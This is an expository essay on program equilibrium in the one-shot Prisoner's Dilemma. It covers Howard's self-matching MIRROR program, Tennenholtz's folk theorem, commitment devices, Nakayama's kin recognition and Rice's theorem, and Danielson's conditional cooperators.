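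J. V. Howard requires each program to move within a specified time or number of steps. He then supposes that some programs run on a fast computer and others on a slow one. The fast programs always have time to calculate what a slow opponent will do. A fast program can therefore copy the move it forecasts a slow opponent will make, instead of copying the opponent's last move as Tit for Tat does. Howard calls this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT.

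This is the imitator's role in Nigel Howard's metagames. The metagames didn't specify who should imitate and who should respond to the imitator, but here the speed of each computer determines its role. The slow program can't run the fast one to the end, so it has to choose its move some other way, which prevents a regress.

According to J. V. Howard, the slow program now faces *Newcomb's problem*. In that puzzle, a person may take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if he predicted that the person would take it alone, and has otherwise left it empty. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes brings a thousand dollars more than taking the closed box alone, but people who take only the closed box usually leave with a million. Similarly, defection dominates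 cooperation for the slow program, but its opponent's move will match its own, so Howard concludes that it should cooperate.

The designer of the slow program doesn't have to settle Newcomb's problem, which philosophers still dispute. She writes the program before the fast one reads it, so her choice affects the forecast. Even someone who would take both boxes could agree that she should write a program that cooperates with TAT-FOR-TAT.

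A programmer can make a slow program cooperate with TAT-FOR-TAT by storing a listing of TAT-FOR-TAT inside it. The slow program cooperates if its opponent matches the listing or is a copy of itself, and otherwise defects. Howard considers a population with one type of fast program and several types of slow program of this kind. Suppose there are two copies of the fast program, TAT-FOR-TAT, which can also recognise each other, and two copies each of two slow types. Each program plays every other program once. Each fast program cooperates in all five of its matches and scores 10. Each slow program cooperates with the two fast programs and its own twin but defects against the two programs of the other slow type, so it scores 8.

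The fast programs do best. TAT-FOR-TAT's advantage is that every type of slow program cooperates with it, while the slow types defect against each other. It always makes the same move as a slow opponent, so it never gets more than that opponent in a match. It gets only 2 even from an unconditional cooperator, when it could have gotten 3 by defecting.

An even faster computer could forecast the fast programs. Howard also considers dropping the time limit and requiring only that every program stop eventually. A program could then simulate *N* steps of its opponent, copy the opponent's move if it finishes within those steps, and play D otherwise. With a larger *N*, a program can forecast more opponents.

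However, two of these programs don't cooperate with each other. Suppose one simulates a thousand steps and the other a million. The thousand-step program runs out of steps before its opponent has finished, so it defects by default. The million-step program has time to see this and copies it. Each gets 1, and the million-step program gains nothing from predicting its opponent's move. If the default were C, both would cooperate. But then any program could exploit the thousand-step program by counting to a thousand before defecting, which a default of D prevents.

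Howard concludes that however complicated a program is, another program can forecast its moves. Raising *N* is not always enough, because a program could look for the number *N* in its opponent's text and count past it before moving. But a forecaster for that program can store its text, run any opponent whose text matches until that opponent moves, and defect against everyone else. The simulation has to end, because the rules require every program to stop. Another program can then forecast the forecaster, and so on without limit, so in Howard's words there would be "no godlike program superior to all others".

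## Comparing program texts instead of predicting moves

A program can respond to its opponent without predicting the opponent's move. In J. V. Howard's tournament, each program receives its opponent's text as data and can check whether it matches its own. Howard's program MIRROR plays C if the texts are identical and D if they differ. Just before his paper went to print, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had independently established the same result and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions* (1984).

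MIRROR always produces a move. It can compare the two texts one character at a time, stopping at the first difference or at the end. If its own text has 800 characters, it needs at most 801 steps, the last to check that the opponent's text ends in the same place. MIRROR never runs the opponent's program, so it finishes even if that program would run forever.

The comparison also has only one possible result, because the texts of both programs exist before either program runs. If Row and Column both use MIRROR, their texts match, so both cooperate. Two imitators could both cooperate or both defect, because each one's rule refers to a move that the other's rule has not yet determined.

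Even the simulating imitator, which runs forever against its own copy, finishes against MIRROR. It runs MIRROR with its own text as input. MIRROR plays D because the two texts differ, and the imitator copies that move.

### How a program can test for its own text

In Howard's tournament a program receives only its opponent's text, so MIRROR must get its own text some other way. It can't store a complete copy of itself. In a 1,000-character program, the copy would take up all 1,000 characters, leaving no room for instructions, and it would have to contain another copy.

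Howard first explains his solution with an algorithm in English. It consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. If we call the instructions T, the complete text is

T "T"

and T tells the reader to check two things about the text under examination:

1. The text begins with the words that appear in quotation marks at the end of these instructions.
2. The rest of the text consists of those same words in quotation marks.

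The words in quotation marks are T, so a text passes both checks only if it is T followed by "T". This is the complete text of the algorithm, although the algorithm contains no complete copy of itself. It needs to store only T, because it can produce the second half by putting quotation marks around T. If T is 400 characters long, the complete text has 802 characters, including the two quotation marks.

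T therefore appears twice, once as instructions to follow and once as words to compare. T mentions quotation marks but doesn't contain any, so the reader can tell where the quotation begins.

Howard then gives a working program of 37 numbered lines in the language BASIC. The first eighteen lines contain the instructions. The next eighteen repeat them, each after the word DATA, which tells the computer to store the line instead of carrying it out. The last line is END.

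The program goes through its stored lines twice while reading the opponent's text. On the first pass, it adds a line number to each stored line and checks that the result matches the opponent's next line. On the second pass, it does the same but adds the word DATA after the line number. It then checks for END. If it finds a difference, it prints "Different Program" and stops. If all 37 lines match, it prints "Same Program". To turn this program into MIRROR, a programmer only has to replace "Different Program" with the move D and "Same Program" with the move C.

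The same method works for any task that requires a program to use its own text. The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, the *recursion theorem*, in the 1930s. Suppose A is any program that takes two texts as input. The theorem says that there is a program R such that, for every text w,

R(w) = A(text of R, w).

In other words, given w, R does whatever A would do given both R's text and w. Now let A play C if its two inputs are the same and D otherwise. R then compares its own text with its opponent's, so R is a matching program. The online post *Loebian cooperation version 2* uses the theorem to construct matching programs this way, and also to construct players that search for proofs about each other.

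Self-reference alone doesn't cause a regress. The recursion theorem gives a program its own text, but not the result of running it. If R used its text to run itself on the same input, it would never finish. MIRROR avoids this because it only compares its text with another program's.

### Five defectors and five MIRRORs

Howard enters five copies of MIRROR and five unconditional defectors in a tournament where each program plays every other program once. A defector gets 1 in each of its nine matches, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR gets 2 from each of the four other MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five defectors:

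4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13.

The simulating imitators missed this score because they never finished their matches against their own copies.

With *m* copies of MIRROR, each one gets an extra point from each of the other *m* − 1 copies, and so finishes *m* − 1 points ahead of a defector. A single MIRROR among defectors therefore does no better than they do. Adding unconditional cooperators does not change the difference, since MIRROR and the defectors both defect against them.

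Once MIRROR is common, a small group of other programs can't do well against it. Suppose five newcomers that cooperate with one another join 95 copies of MIRROR. Each newcomer gets 2 from each of the four others and at most 1 from each MIRROR, so at most 103 in total. Each MIRROR gets 188 from the other 94 copies and at least 5 from the newcomers. If programs with higher scores leave more descendants, the newcomers die out. Howard therefore considers a population of MIRRORs a solution to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in the same sense that a population of Tit for Tat players is a solution to the repeated game.

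A program can also recognize its twin faster by reading its text than by observing its behavior. A program that J. Graaskamp submitted to Robert Axelrod's tournaments tried to identify its twin from its opponent's first 56 moves. That method cannot work in a game with only one move, but MIRROR can identify its twin before either has moved.

### Why MIRROR is a best reply to itself

In a tournament, a program's score depends on the other entrants. We can also ask whether Row has any reason to submit a different program if she knows that Column will submit MIRROR.

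If Row submits MIRROR too, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and she gets 2. If she submits any other program, the texts differ and Column's program defects. She then gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates. MIRROR is therefore her only best reply. The same is true for Column, so a pair of MIRRORs is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

The dominance argument doesn't apply here, because Column's move depends on which program Row submits. Row would get 3 if she could defect while Column cooperated, but Column's MIRROR cooperates only with a copy of itself, and that copy cooperates in return. If Row changed her copy so that it defected after a match, its text would no longer match Column's, and Column's MIRROR would defect.

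Howard says that his model completely clarifies Rapoport's strange argument that a player should choose as if choosing for both. When Row chooses between MIRROR and defection, she compares the 2 from mutual cooperation with the 1 from mutual defection. She only has to know what Column's program does when it finds a difference between the two programs, and doesn't have to assume that Column is rational or that her choice forces his.

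Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if Column submits a program that always defects, no program gets Row more than 1. And unlike defection in the original game, submitting MIRROR isn't a dominant strategy. Suppose Column submits a program that cooperates with one particular unconditional defector and defects against every other program. Row gets 3 by submitting that defector, but only 1 by submitting MIRROR. Column would have no good reason to submit such a program, but a dominant strategy must do at least as well as its rivals against every possible opponent.

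### Are two copies one player?

One might object that two players with the same program are effectively the same individual, so there is no real Prisoner's Dilemma between them. Howard replies that the players don't have to be the same in every respect. A program could look for the part of its opponent that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperate if that part matches its own, even if the rest of the two programs were completely different. They could even keep different records of earlier games, provided that neither consulted its records when playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard compares such programs to twins, who are separate individuals despite having the same genes.

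He also distinguishes this from cooperation between relatives. Biologists explain some cooperation by the genes relatives share, since a gene may benefit when one of its carriers makes a sacrifice. If each player counted both players' payoffs equally, the payoffs would be as follows.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

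Each player would then do better by cooperating whatever the other did, so there would be no dilemma. MIRROR works without this change. Each copy receives only its own payoff, which is still higher when it defects alone than when both copies cooperate.

Howard's last example uses two different programs, P and Q. Each recognises and cooperates with the other but doesn't recognise a copy of itself, so P defects against another P. One way to write them is to give them the same text except for a label at the beginning, which is 1 in P and 2 in Q. Each program then checks that its opponent's text is the same as its own but with the other label. Howard calls this a model of symbiosis, in which members of different species benefit each other.

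This answers the objection, I think, because P and Q are different programs and still cooperate for the same reason as two MIRRORs.

The payoffs also go to the people who submitted the programs. Two people who submit the same text are still two people, just as they would be if they signed copies of the same contract.

Biologists have considered whether a gene could produce both a visible label, such as a green beard, and a tendency to help others with the label. Mutants that grew the beard without helping anyone could exploit this arrangement. In Howard's model, the program plays the role of the gene and is its own label, so it can't have the label without the behavior. He doubts that organisms ever recognize each other's genetic code directly.

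### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, extends the idea to games with any finite number of players and moves. He starts from the principle, in John von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC, an early computer, that a program is both a set of instructions a computer can carry out and a file that programs, including itself, can read. The matching program uses both facts, because its instructions treat programs as files.

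In Tennenholtz's setting, each player submits a program to a computer. For example, two programmers may be deciding whether to share their disk space with the public. Each would most like to withhold their own space while the other shares. Both can submit a program that shares if the two submitted texts are the same and withholds otherwise. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs such that no player can gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of the text-matching program are an equilibrium for the same reason that two MIRRORs are.

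Tennenholtz's programming language has an expression, MY PROGRAM, that refers to the text of the program containing it, so his programs don't need Howard's quotation method. The language also has no loops, so every program ends. A program can compare texts but can't run another player's program, so nobody can submit a program that imitates another by simulating it. Tennenholtz allows other languages as long as every program reaches a move whatever the other players submit.

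Tennenholtz also suggests giving a very low payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program. He requires each program to work against every possible opponent, so a failure is always the fault of whoever submitted the faulty program. Bastianello and Ismail's penalty for disagreement falls on both players, since a player who imitates and one who does the opposite each have a good rule, and the rules fail only in combination.

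### A folk theorem for programs

Program equilibria can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. A player's *threat point* is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she makes her best reply to what they do. In our Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, since the other player can defect and her best reply is to defect too. By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, a combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can get it by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and it gives every player at least her threat point.

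To prove that such an outcome can be an equilibrium, he writes a single program for all the players to submit. It contains each player's part in the target outcome, along with instructions for punishing each player who might deviate. The program then works as follows:

1. It compares the text of each of the other players' programs with its own.
2. If it finds a difference, it plays its part in holding the player who submitted that text to her threat point.
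3. If all the texts match, it plays its part in the target outcome.

A player who submits a different program therefore gets at most her threat point, and the target already gives her at least that much. The programs don't need to predict her move, because they respond to the difference in her program's text.

Players can submit identical texts and still play different parts. The computer gives each program its player's index (1 for the first player, 2 for the second, and so on), and the program uses the index to look up its part. Suppose the target in the Prisoner's Dilemma is for Row always to cooperate and for Column to cooperate with probability 0.6. Row expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while Column expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Row gets half as much as Column, but she would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. This is also an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't explain why players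 would choose the program that treats them equally.

No program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma can give Row less than 1, because she could submit a program that always defects. With four or more players, even a player who defects unconditionally could receive Bastianello and Ismail's penalty. By contrast, Tennenholtz's programs all produce moves whatever a player submits, so she always receives the payoff of an outcome in the original game.

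Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs doesn't need the authority to carry out the moves they select. If nobody else has that authority either, a player could see the result and then make a different move, and Robinson's objection to metagames would apply here too.

### Devices that respond to devices

Players can also compare objects other than programs. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) uses the term *commitment device* for anything that selects a player's move for her, such as a lawyer, a contract or a newspaper advertisement. In their model, a device must respond to the opponent's device rather than to the move that the opponent's device selects.

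They illustrate the difference with two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises, because each price would have to be $50 lower than the other. A newspaper could refuse to print such advertisements, or it could require promises to refer only to the competitor's *posted* price. Each shop then subtracts $50 from the other's posted price of $500, and both sell at $450. This removes the contradiction, but neither shop ends up cheaper than the other, although the original promises seemed to offer that.

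More generally, suppose Row chooses a device d₁ and Column chooses a device d₂. A response function R assigns exactly one pair of moves, R(d₁, d₂), to each pair of devices. Nigel Howard had already guaranteed a single outcome by putting the players' strategies on different levels. Here, both players can choose from the same list of devices, and a device can be paired with a copy of itself, because the list doesn't have to contain a device for every conceivable pattern of responses.

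In another of their examples, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can be cooperative or aggressive. Each spouse may choose a move directly or hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know one another's types. With our payoffs, Row gets the following:

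| Row's choice | Column: flexible lawyer | Column: tough lawyer | Column: cooperates without a lawyer | Column: defects without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperates without a lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defects without a lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The flexible lawyer is at least as good as the other options in every column, and better than all of them in the first. If both spouses hire one, they cooperate. A flexible lawyer works like MIRROR but recognises a professional type instead of a text. Unlike MIRROR, which was not dominant among all possible programs, she is a dominant choice here because the list contains no device that rewards defectors and punishes flexible lawyers.

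Kalai and colleagues also want commitment to be voluntary. Each player must be able to play the original game without a device, and no device may respond to that player's choice of move. A flexible lawyer therefore has to treat all unrepresented opponents alike. If she cooperated with those about to cooperate, she would also have to cooperate with those about to defect.

### Sharing a lottery

Kalai and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two-player games that covers more outcomes than Tennenholtz's. The extra outcomes matter when the players would like to take turns but play only once. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, each gets 0. They could expect 5 each by tossing a coin to decide who gives way. But if each gives way independently with the same probability, they sometimes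 both fight or both give way, so the most they can expect is 3⅛ each, when that probability is ⅜.

The devices in the proof let the players create a shared coin toss without a referee. Each player submits a plan, a fall-back move, and a number between 0 and 1. If the plans are the same, the devices add the two numbers, keep the fractional part of the sum, and use it to select an outcome. If the plans differ, each device makes its fall-back move.

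For example, both plans might have Row fight alone if the result is below ½ and Column fight alone otherwise. If the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so Row fights and Column gives way. A player who picks her number at random makes every result equally likely, whatever number the other player picks, so neither can bias the lottery. Neither gains by submitting a different plan, because the other player's fall-back move is to fight, which leaves the player who switched plans with at most 2.

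These devices match only the plans. Two players with different numbers and different fall-back moves can therefore cooperate, whereas Tennenholtz's program requires the complete texts to be the same. Kalai and colleagues point out that Tennenholtz's equilibria are also more limited because each of his players submits one definite program, while players in their model may choose a device at random.

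The theorem allows many equilibria, so the players need a way to agree on one plan. Kalai and colleagues imagine a real estate office with many possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. The buyer and seller are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking first. Their conversation doesn't have to be binding, because once each knows which contract the other will sign, each wants to sign the same one.

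### Matching is not conditional cooperation

Tennenholtz says that program equilibrium gives a precise meaning to instructions such as "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". A matching program follows a different rule, which compares the two program texts instead of predicting the opponent's move. The next table shows how MIRROR plays against four opponents.

| Column's program | Column's move | MIRROR's move | Same move? |
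|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of MIRROR | C | C | yes |
| Always defects | D | D | yes |
| Simulating imitator | D | D | yes |
| Always cooperates | C | D | no |

MIRROR cooperates *only if* its opponent does, because it cooperates only with its own copies and they cooperate in return, so it can never get the sucker's payoff of 0. But it doesn't always cooperate *if* its opponent does, since it defects against an unconditional cooperator. Someone who said "I will if you will" and then stayed at home while her friend went for a walk would have broken her word. Danielson's conditional cooperator and the imitator would both cooperate with an unconditional cooperator.

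This defection gives MIRROR a score of 3 instead of 2, so a designer who cares only about her score has no reason to prevent it. A designer who wanted a conditional cooperator could add the text of one unconditional cooperator to the program and have the program cooperate with that text too. The program would still always produce a move, but it would keep defecting against unconditional cooperators with other texts.

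MIRROR's treatment of the simulating imitator is different because it leaves both players worse off. The imitator would have cooperated if MIRROR had, and each would have got 2 instead of 1. MIRROR doesn't detect this because it stops at the first difference between the texts. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof as "very brittle" and study programs that respond in the same way to opponents that act alike.

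## Cooperating with more than exact copies

Howard points out that a few extra spaces can stop two matching programs from cooperating. A programmer can copy the self-recognising program, insert some spaces in one of its lines, and make the same change in the stored copy of that line. The result is another matching program that cooperates with its own copies, but it and the original defect against each other. Howard remarks that divisions over such small differences also occur in the real world.

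Call the two versions dialects. If five programs of each dialect enter Howard's tournament, each gets 2 from the four others that share its dialect and 1 from the five that don't:

4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13.

If all ten recognised one another, each would get 9 × 2 = 18, so the spaces lowered every program's score by five points. The five MIRRORs that faced five unconditional defectors also got 13 each, because a MIRROR scores the same against a program in another dialect as against a defector. With ten dialects of one program each, each program would get 9, the same as in a tournament of defectors.

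Competition can remove the smaller dialect. If six programs share one dialect and four share the other, the six score 5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 14 each and the four score 3 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 12 each. If programs with higher scores leave more descendants, the larger dialect spreads until it is the only one left, even though programs in the smaller group cooperated with each other just as readily. But two separate populations may already have settled on different dialects. A few programs that move from one to the other will then die out, as small groups of newcomers do in any population of MIRRORs.

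### Choosing a common text

People who submit programs can try to choose the same dialect. If Row and Column both intend to submit matching programs, they face the following choice.

| | Column submits dialect A | Column submits dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row submits dialect A** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Row submits dialect B** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a coordination problem, like the two drivers' choice of which side of the road to use. Neither player wants to exploit the other, but neither can tell which dialect to pick. If each picks at random from *n* dialects, they match with probability 1/*n*, so each has an expected payoff of 1 + 1/*n*. With a thousand dialects, that is 1.001, hardly more than the 1 they would get by defecting.

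A matching program never gets less than 1, whichever dialect it meets, so Row loses nothing by submitting one instead of a defector. Players who can't talk beforehand might also look for a conspicuous text. In Howard's ideal population, every player uses the program printed in his appendix. A published program is easier to settle on than one of many equally good alternatives, though players would still have to copy it exactly, including the spaces.

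Choosing a program text is harder when different texts favor different players. Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows a program that gives Row 1.2 and Column 2.4, and another that reverses these payoffs.

| | Column submits the text that favors Row | Column submits the text that favors Column |
|---|---|---|
| **Row submits the text that favors Row** | 2.4, 1.2 | 1, 1 |
| **Row submits the text that favors Column** | 1, 1 | 1.2, 2.4 |

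Each player would rather accept the other's text than have no match, but would prefer that the other accept. If neither accepts, both defect and get 1. They could settle on MIRROR, which gives them 2 each, but a player who is sure the other will accept has no reason to agree to it. Better methods of recognition can prevent failures between programs that would have led to the same outcome and differ only in how their designers wrote them, but they can't remove this conflict, because the players disagree about which outcome to reach.

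### Matching part of a program

The simplest improvement is to delete the spaces from both programs' texts before comparing them. Programs that differ only in spacing then match. The match is mutual because any program that passes the test contains the same instruction to delete spaces.

Ignoring a difference is safe only if it can't affect a program's move. In some programming languages, the spaces at the beginning of a line determine which instructions a condition controls. If a matching program in such a language ignored spaces when comparing texts, a cheat could copy it and shift one line so that the copy defected after a match. The original would still cooperate with the copy and get 0.

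Howard's suggestion of comparing only the subroutines that play the Prisoner's Dilemma lets many more programs cooperate. The designers have to agree only on that subroutine. They can improve everything else and their programs will still cooperate.

But the comparison has to find the subroutine that determines the opponent's move. Suppose a designer's program runs the approved subroutine, then discards the result and defects. A program that merely searched her program's text for the subroutine would find it and cooperate. Howard's stricter condition requires the matching subroutine to be the one that the program *uses* when it plays the game. In an arbitrary program, identifying that subroutine can be as hard as determining the move itself. The organiser could solve this by requiring every entry to put its Prisoner's Dilemma subroutine in a labelled section and running only that section when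 the game is played. The players would then be back to exact matching on a shorter text.

Programs can match without being alike. Howard's P and Q recognise each other but not their own copies. If five copies of each enter the tournament, every program cooperates with the five of the other type and defects against the other four of its own. Each program scores 5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 14, one more than with two dialects of MIRROR.

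P and Q also fare differently under selection. With six copies of P and four of Q, each P gets 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13 and each Q gets 6 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 15. The rarer type does better, so neither drives the other out. Since the two texts differ only in a label, a designer could write a program that accepts either label. Ten such programs would get 18 each, whatever their labels.

### Why a program can't test for the same behavior

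All of these methods require the designer to decide beforehand which differences to allow. A program that cooperated with every opponent that behaved the same way, whatever the opponent's code, would be better, but Nakayama explains in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* why nobody can write one.

The obstacle is Rice's theorem, which concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, such as "always plays D" or "makes the same moves as MIRROR against every opponent". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has the property.

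The theorem follows from the halting problem. Suppose a program T could always determine whether a program makes the same moves as MIRROR. For any program X, we can write a program Y that first runs X and then does what MIRROR does. Y makes the same moves as MIRROR if X finishes, and never moves if X runs forever, so we could find out whether X finishes by applying T to Y. No program can do that for every X, so T can't exist.

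The difficulty remains even if only programs that always finish are admitted, as in Howard's tournament. Y can be changed to count the characters in its opponent's text and run X for that many steps. If X has not finished by then, Y makes MIRROR's move; otherwise it makes the other move. This version of Y always finishes. If X never finishes, Y makes the same moves as MIRROR against every opponent, but if X finishes after a million steps, Y differs from MIRROR against every opponent whose text has at least a million characters. So even a tester that worked only on programs that always finish would solve the halting problem.

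Limiting the length of the texts would make the number of opponents finite, so a tester could in principle try them all. This would take far too long, because an alphabet of a hundred characters allows 100¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of a thousand characters.

So a wider match has to rely on a similarity that a program can check and defectors can't have. Any such similarity will exclude some programs that behave correctly. Nakayama proves that for any relation between programs that a program can always check, there is a player that cooperates with exactly those opponents that stand in that relation to it. Most such players are useless. One could cooperate with every opponent whose text is longer than its own, but two of these would never both cooperate when they met. Another could cooperate with every opponent whose text has an even number of characters, but any defector could exploit it by adding a space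 if needed.

### Families of programs

Nakayama bases the likeness between programs on kinship. Suppose we start with one program and add instructions that don't affect its moves, such as an instruction to add 0 to a number. If there are two kinds of such instruction to choose from, one addition gives 2 possible programs, two give 4, and the number doubles with each further addition. These programs, called the *descendants* of the first, all make the same moves as each other against any given opponent, and a program can recognise them by how they were built.

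More generally, Nakayama identifies every program by its Gödel number. Descendants make the same moves as their ancestor, and he assumes three more things about them:

1. A program can always determine whether one given program is a descendant of another.
2. A descendant's number is never lower than its ancestor's.
3. If two sets of descendants overlap, one of them contains the other.

Each program counts as its own ancestor and its own descendant. Two programs are *kin* if they have a common ancestor. By the second assumption, a common ancestor can't have a higher number than either of them, so a program can check kinship by trying each possible ancestor in turn. If the two numbers are 40 and 55, it only has to try the numbers from 0 to 40. By the third assumption, if A is kin to B and B is kin to C, then A is kin to C, so the programs divide into separate families.

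A *kin-recognising* program plays C if its opponent is kin to it and D otherwise. Its kin are supposed to be kin-recognisers too, which looks circular, but the recursion theorem again resolves this by giving the program its own number. The program applies the kinship test to that number and its opponent's, and the result doesn't depend on either program's move. Its kin make the same moves as it does, so they also cooperate with members of the family and no others. If the program is the only member of its family, it is MIRROR.

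A family can have infinitely many members, and they all get 2 against one another. An outsider gets at most 1 against any of them, since they all defect against it. Nakayama therefore calls the members *collectively evolutionarily stable*. Any two members are best replies to each other, and no outsider is a best reply to any member, so a small group of invaders can't do as well as the members. The proportions of the different members may change over time without affecting anyone's payoff.

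### A program that sacrifices itself

A program can check whether another program belongs to a family, but Rice's theorem implies that no program can check whether another behaves like a member. Some program must therefore behave exactly like a member without belonging to the family. It cooperates with every member, as members do, but they all defect against it because it is not in the family. For the same reason, it defects against its own copies.

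A careless copyist of Howard's program could produce such a program. He could insert the extra spaces in the instructions, in the stored copy, or in both, but only inserting them in both creates a new dialect.

| Where the copyist inserts the spaces | Whom the new program cooperates with | Whether they cooperate in return |
|---|---|---|
| In both places | its own copies | yes |
| Only in the instructions | the original | no |
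| Only in the stored copy | the new dialect | no |

In the second row, the program still compares its opponents with the original text, so it cooperates with the original. The original defects because of the extra spaces. If five correct copies and five faulty ones enter the tournament, each correct copy gets 2 from each of the other four correct copies and 3 from each faulty copy, for a total of 23. Each faulty copy gets nothing from the correct copies and 1 from each of the other four faulty ones, for a total of 4.

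Nakayama calls such programs altruistic and attributes their altruism to the limits of what programs can compute. They die out under selection, which he takes to fit the observation that one-sided sacrifice is rarer than mutual help. But the faulty copy's procedure is not generous. It cooperates only with partners that match its description of its twin, and that description is wrong. Nakayama's earlier paper, *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, gives a simpler case. Exchanging MIRROR's two moves produces a program that defects against its own copies and cooperates with every other program.

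Kin-recognisers from different families don't cooperate with each other. They follow the same policy towards their relatives, but each treats the other as a stranger. A program that cooperated with kin-recognisers from every family would have to identify them by their behavior, which Rice's theorem rules out. This task is even harder than the halting problem. If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm that it does. Nakayama notes that no procedure can similarly confirm every program that is a kin-recogniser, or every program that isn't.

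He doesn't regard this as a defect and suggests that kin-recognisers may be a logically maximal extension of matching. But any particular family can be made larger. A designer who admits three kinds of redundant instruction gets a larger family than one who admits two. Designers who want to cooperate still have to agree on a definition of kinship, but this leaves each of them much more freedom than agreeing on a single text.

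### Danielson's conditional and reciprocal cooperators

A kin-recogniser still defects against any player outside its family, including unconditional cooperators and imitators that would have cooperated with it. Danielson wanted players that could cooperate with other kinds of opponents. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he used matching for only part of the problem.

According to Philipps, Danielson confined his moral players to a single game because he regarded cooperation for future gains as a form of selfishness. Each player knows the other's strategy. Danielson wrote the players in Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and rules that the computer uses to derive answers to questions. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a critical notice of the book, quotes his remark that Prolog "goes a remarkable way towards that philosophical dream, the automatic argument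 testing machine".

Prolog makes the circle in conditional cooperation easy to see. Suppose a programmer writes the rule

X cooperates with Y if Y cooperates with X.

If Ann and Bob both follow this rule and we ask whether Ann cooperates with Bob, the computer goes back and forth between the two players forever. Now suppose the programmer puts another rule before this one:

X cooperates with Y if X and Y have the same program.

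Prolog tries rules in the order they appear. If Ann and Bob have the same program, Prolog answers yes before it reaches the rule that would make it loop forever.

Philipps has players with the same rule cooperate by default, which serves the same purpose, and he credits Danielson with having proposed a more restricted version. His rules are short tables of moves, so a player can compare two of them directly. But two programs can carry out the same rule in different ways, and by Rice's theorem no general test can tell whether they do, so programs have to compare something narrower, such as their texts.

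The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Danielson constructed approximations to constrained maximization and reciprocal cooperation that cooperate with their own copies. They are approximations because his original rules don't determine what two copies should do. The conditional cooperator is his version of constrained maximization. The next table shows what Row gets when these two players and the two unconditional ones meet.

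| Row's program | Column: Cu | Column: Du | Column: conditional cooperator | Column: reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cu** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Du** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All sixteen pairs have a definite result. The two conditional players differ only against an unconditional cooperator, where the reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 3.

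### How matching and testing fit together

Two short programs can illustrate how players get these results. They are not Danielson's own, but they make every move in the table. The conditional cooperator works as follows:

1. If the opponent's text is the same as its own, it plays C.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent against itself and copies the move.

The reciprocal cooperator has the same first step and a different second one:

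1. If the opponent's text is the same as its own, it plays C.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent against Cu and then against Du. It plays C if the opponent cooperates with Cu and defects against Du, and otherwise plays D.

The reciprocal cooperator runs the opponent against two stand-ins, Cu and Du. This tests whether the opponent would return cooperation and punish defection, without requiring the reciprocal cooperator to determine its own move first.

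When the two programs meet, the reciprocal cooperator runs the conditional cooperator against each stand-in. The conditional cooperator copies Cu's cooperation and Du's defection, so it passes the test and the reciprocal cooperator plays C. The conditional cooperator runs the reciprocal cooperator, gets C as the output, and plays C too. All of these simulations finish.

Without the initial matching step, two conditional cooperators would run each other forever. Two reciprocal cooperators would finish but defect, because each would find that its opponent defects against Cu and conclude that the opponent doesn't return cooperation.

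Program matching cooperates only with exact copies of itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson's conditional cooperator, like other programs for constrained maximization, can't be coherently paired with every opponent. The encyclopedia doesn't list the pairs that fail, but we can work out what the two programs above do against some other opponents.

| Opponent | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
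|---|---|---|
| The same program with an extra space | neither program finishes | both defect |
| Simulating imitator | neither program finishes | both cooperate |
| Simulating opposite-player | neither program finishes | it defects and the opponent cooperates |

In the first row, the extra space makes the match fail, so each program goes on to its second step. This is the same fragility that MIRROR has, but here conditional cooperators fail to determine a move as well as failing to cooperate. A wider match, such as one based on kinship, would fix this row but not the others. In the last row, the two rules contradict each other, so no fix could make both programs follow their rules.

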